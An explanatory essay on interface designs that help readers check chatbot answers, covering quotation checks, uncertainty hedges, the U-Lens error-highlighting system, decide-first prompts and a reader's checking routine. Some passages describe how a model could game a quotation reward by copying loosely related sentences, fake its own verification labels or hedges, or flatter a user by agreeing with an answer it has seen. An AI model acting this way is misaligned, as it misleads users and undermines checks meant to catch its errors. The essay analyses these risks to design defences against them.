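Such a measure tolerates small differences, but a small difference can reverse the meaning. Suppose a page says "Boiled eggs are not safe after a week in the fridge", and a chatbot quotes it without the "not". Of the 21 words in the two sentences combined, 20 have a match, so the similarity is about 95%. A check that accepts anything above 90% would pass the false quotation.

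Requiring quotations to match their sources exactly would catch a missing "not" but raise many false alarms. *VetScore* (2026) examined quotations in AI answers to veterinary questions and found exact matches for 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's quotations but only 42% of those from Mistral Small 4, a smaller model. Most mismatches were formatting differences or fair paraphrases. A better design might ignore spacing and punctuation but highlight every changed or missing word, so that readers can easily see when a "not" has been dropped.

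A word-for-word quotation may still not support the claim it accompanies. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to back up each claim in their medical answers with such quotations. Claude Opus 5 provided them for 98.0% of its claims, but fully substantiated only 37.1% of its claims. An interface that put a green tick beside every genuine quotation would therefore tick nearly every claim, including most of those without full support.

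A model rewarded for each genuine quotation can game the check most easily by copying any sentence on roughly the right topic. To discourage this, the reward would have to depend on whether the quotation supports the claim, with people checking a random sample. Each quotation that doesn't support its claim would then risk a penalty.

The check's result also needs to appear somewhere the model can't write, or the model could type the same label itself. Showing only failed checks would avoid a row of reassuring ticks. Browser makers moved from padlocks to warnings for the same reason. The interface could remove a dead link or an altered quotation, so the reader wouldn't need to notice anything.

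### Hedges that follow the model's own uncertainty

Hedges would be more useful if models put them in the right places. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, developed a training method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other nine that do not contradict it. This share is the model's confidence in the answer.
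3. Add a phrase that people associate with that level of confidence, such as "likely" for 55 to 70% or "very likely" for 80 to 90%.
4. Train the model on these answers, so that it learns to add a suitable phrase without answering ten times.

Suppose a model is asked ten times how long boiled eggs keep, and it answers "a week" seven times and "a month" three times. Each "a week" agrees with six of the other nine answers (67%), so it counts as "likely". Each "a month" agrees with only two (22%), so it counts as "unlikely".

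The researchers scored how well the model's wording matched its confidence, where 0.5 means the two are unrelated and 1 is a perfect match. Training raised the score of OLMo2 13B, an open-weight model, from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the model to express uncertainty raised it only to 0.58. Training lowered the model's accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. The training took about two and a half hours on one processor, after 15 hours of preparing the examples, so cost is not a serious obstacle for a company.

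The method needs no answer key because it only compares the model's answers with each other. But if all ten answers are "a month", the model learns to present that answer as certain, even if it is wrong. The researchers tested only short factual answers and did not test whether the hedges helped readers.

Some of the hedged answers would be confusing. On one set of hard questions, the trained model described over half of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". For example, it wrote, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." A reader might think the model was ruling Elsley out, when he was its best guess, though a poor one. Saying "I don't know" would have been clearer.

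A company could imitate this design by training its chatbot to say "very likely" no matter how confident it is. Later training on people's ratings could also remove accurate hedges, if raters prefer answers that sound sure. Outsiders can detect both problems by asking the chatbot the same questions many times and checking whether it sounds less sure when its answers vary more. If they publish the results, a company that fakes its hedges risks losing customers.

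Asking a chatbot the same question several times won't expose a false page that an attacker has planted, however. The chatbot may read that page each time and repeat the same false answer, and so appear certain. Giving it different sources for each attempt would force the attacker to plant the claim in many places.

### Finding the doubtful parts of a long answer

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and few readers will check them all. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to help readers choose which ones to check. The system picks out details, sentences and passages and estimates how likely each is to be unsupported, mainly from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. It also looks for statements that seem to conflict. It lists the most doubtful parts first, each with an explanation of what might be wrong and a suggested way to check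 it.

In the experiment, 18 people prepared AI-written background material for a teammate and could check only five things in each text. They worked on one text with U-Lens and another with a simpler interface that labelled the support for each sentence as low, medium or high.

| | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on something that was not wrong, out of five | 0.13 | 1.75 |
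| Correct judgements after checking | 72.5% | 62.5% (difference not significant) |
| Mental effort, out of 7 | 3.94 | 5.56 |

U-Lens clearly helped people use their checks on real errors. It may also have helped them judge what they found, but the experiment was too small to show it. People chose the system's main suggested action in only 43 of 90 checks, so they were not simply following its suggestions.

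The low number of wasted checks shows that the parts people checked usually contained errors, but not that U-Lens found most of the errors in the text. If a text had 12 errors and U-Lens marked six, someone could use all five checks on real errors and still leave at least seven uncorrected. Several participants worried about this. One said that if an error was in a sentence U-Lens had not marked, "there is no way I would verify that sentence".

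The absence of a mark can therefore become a surface trust cue. A false statement that the model produces with high confidence gets no mark, so this cue can mislead readers without anyone copying it. A designer could reduce the problem by choosing one of every five checks at random from the unmarked text. These checks could catch unmarked falsehoods and would help estimate how many errors the system misses.

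U-Lens also needs access to the model's word probabilities. The researchers used a small open-weight model, but an outsider could not add U-Lens to a chatbot whose developer keeps these probabilities private.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A designer can make people think before they see a cue, rather than improve the cue itself. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI's suggestions were right for three quarters of the meals. The researchers compared designs that showed the suggestion at once with three that interrupted people. In these three, people either made their own choice first and could then change it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

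| | Suggestion shown at once | Interrupting designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient to replace when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Across all the meals, the interruptions made almost no difference to accuracy, but they probably improved discrimination. The published averages imply that people followed right suggestions about 72% of the time when they saw them immediately and 67% with an interruption. Discrimination would then have risen from about 8 points to 19. Because most suggestions were right, following slightly fewer of the right ones cancelled out the benefit of rejecting more of the wrong ones, as in the invented example of cues A and B.

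The three interrupting designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than waiting. People found these designs more complex than seeing the suggestion right away. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. The benefits were somewhat greater for people who enjoy mental effort.

The approach doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three such interruptions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Deciding first can also make people resist correct advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), some people who had read a long text and formed a strong opinion seemed to reject correct suggestions.

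Newer experiments with language models suggest that a chatbot's effect depends on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people seven documents about polluted water and asked them to write an essay recommending what a city council should do. With only 10 minutes, people who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone. With 30 minutes, people who began alone wrote better essays. The researchers found no errors in the chatbot's use of the documents during their own trials, so the experiment shows how timing affects people's reasoning but not whether it helps them catch wrong answers.

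In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) measured overreliance among 214 participants who reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Asking people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance without making the task feel harder. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although people found that question more helpful. Asking both questions was no better than asking about assumptions alone, so more interruptions don't necessarily help.

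When people decide first, an attacker has no cue to copy, but people can get past the question by entering anything. If the chatbot sees the person's answer before giving its own, it can also just agree, and the person may mistake flattery for independent confirmation. Software can prevent this by storing the chatbot's answer before the person types theirs. Stopping people from rushing is harder, and a company that wants a popular product has a reason to remove the question. Keeping the question may be easier for a few serious decisions, such as the dose of a drug, than for every question people ask the chatbot.

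### What a reader can do in two minutes

Readers can get some of the benefits of these designs without waiting for companies to build them. In two minutes, a reader can often check the claim that would do the most harm if it were wrong, though not the whole of a long answer.

1. Open the source cited for that claim. If there isn't one, search for the claim yourself.
2. Find the passage that supports it. Searching the page for a number or an unusual word is usually quicker than reading from the top. Check that the passage is about the same thing, and look for words such as "not", "may" or "in mice" that the answer left out.
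3. Look for an independent source, which means one that did not get the claim from the first. Ten websites that repeat the same press release count as one source.

To check the egg answer's claim of "a week", a reader could open the food safety agency's page, search for "week", make sure the sentence is about cooked eggs in their shells, and then see what another country's agency advises.

The evidence that opening the source helps is reasonably good. People who opened links in the Theta experiment or clicked Liao and Sundar's verification button accepted fewer wrong answers, though some of them may have been more careful to begin with.

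Jain and colleagues' experiment supports the second step more directly, because they decided who saw the quotations. Reading a relevant passage improved people's judgement even when they did not know what the assistant had concluded. But the passages were already on the screen, and readers who have to find one themselves may give up or pick the wrong one.

The evidence for checking a second source is more mixed. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where the wrong answers were common online, people who used ordinary web search were no more accurate. The main argument for this step is that people can detect a planted page only by checking a source from elsewhere. None of these experiments compared people who were taught all three steps with people who were not.

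Two minutes may also be too short. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, checking a claim on Wikipedia and writing down a judgement took about four minutes with the simpler interface and three with U-Lens. If a reader runs out of time, the claim is still unchecked, and they can put off acting on it or ask someone who knows the subject.
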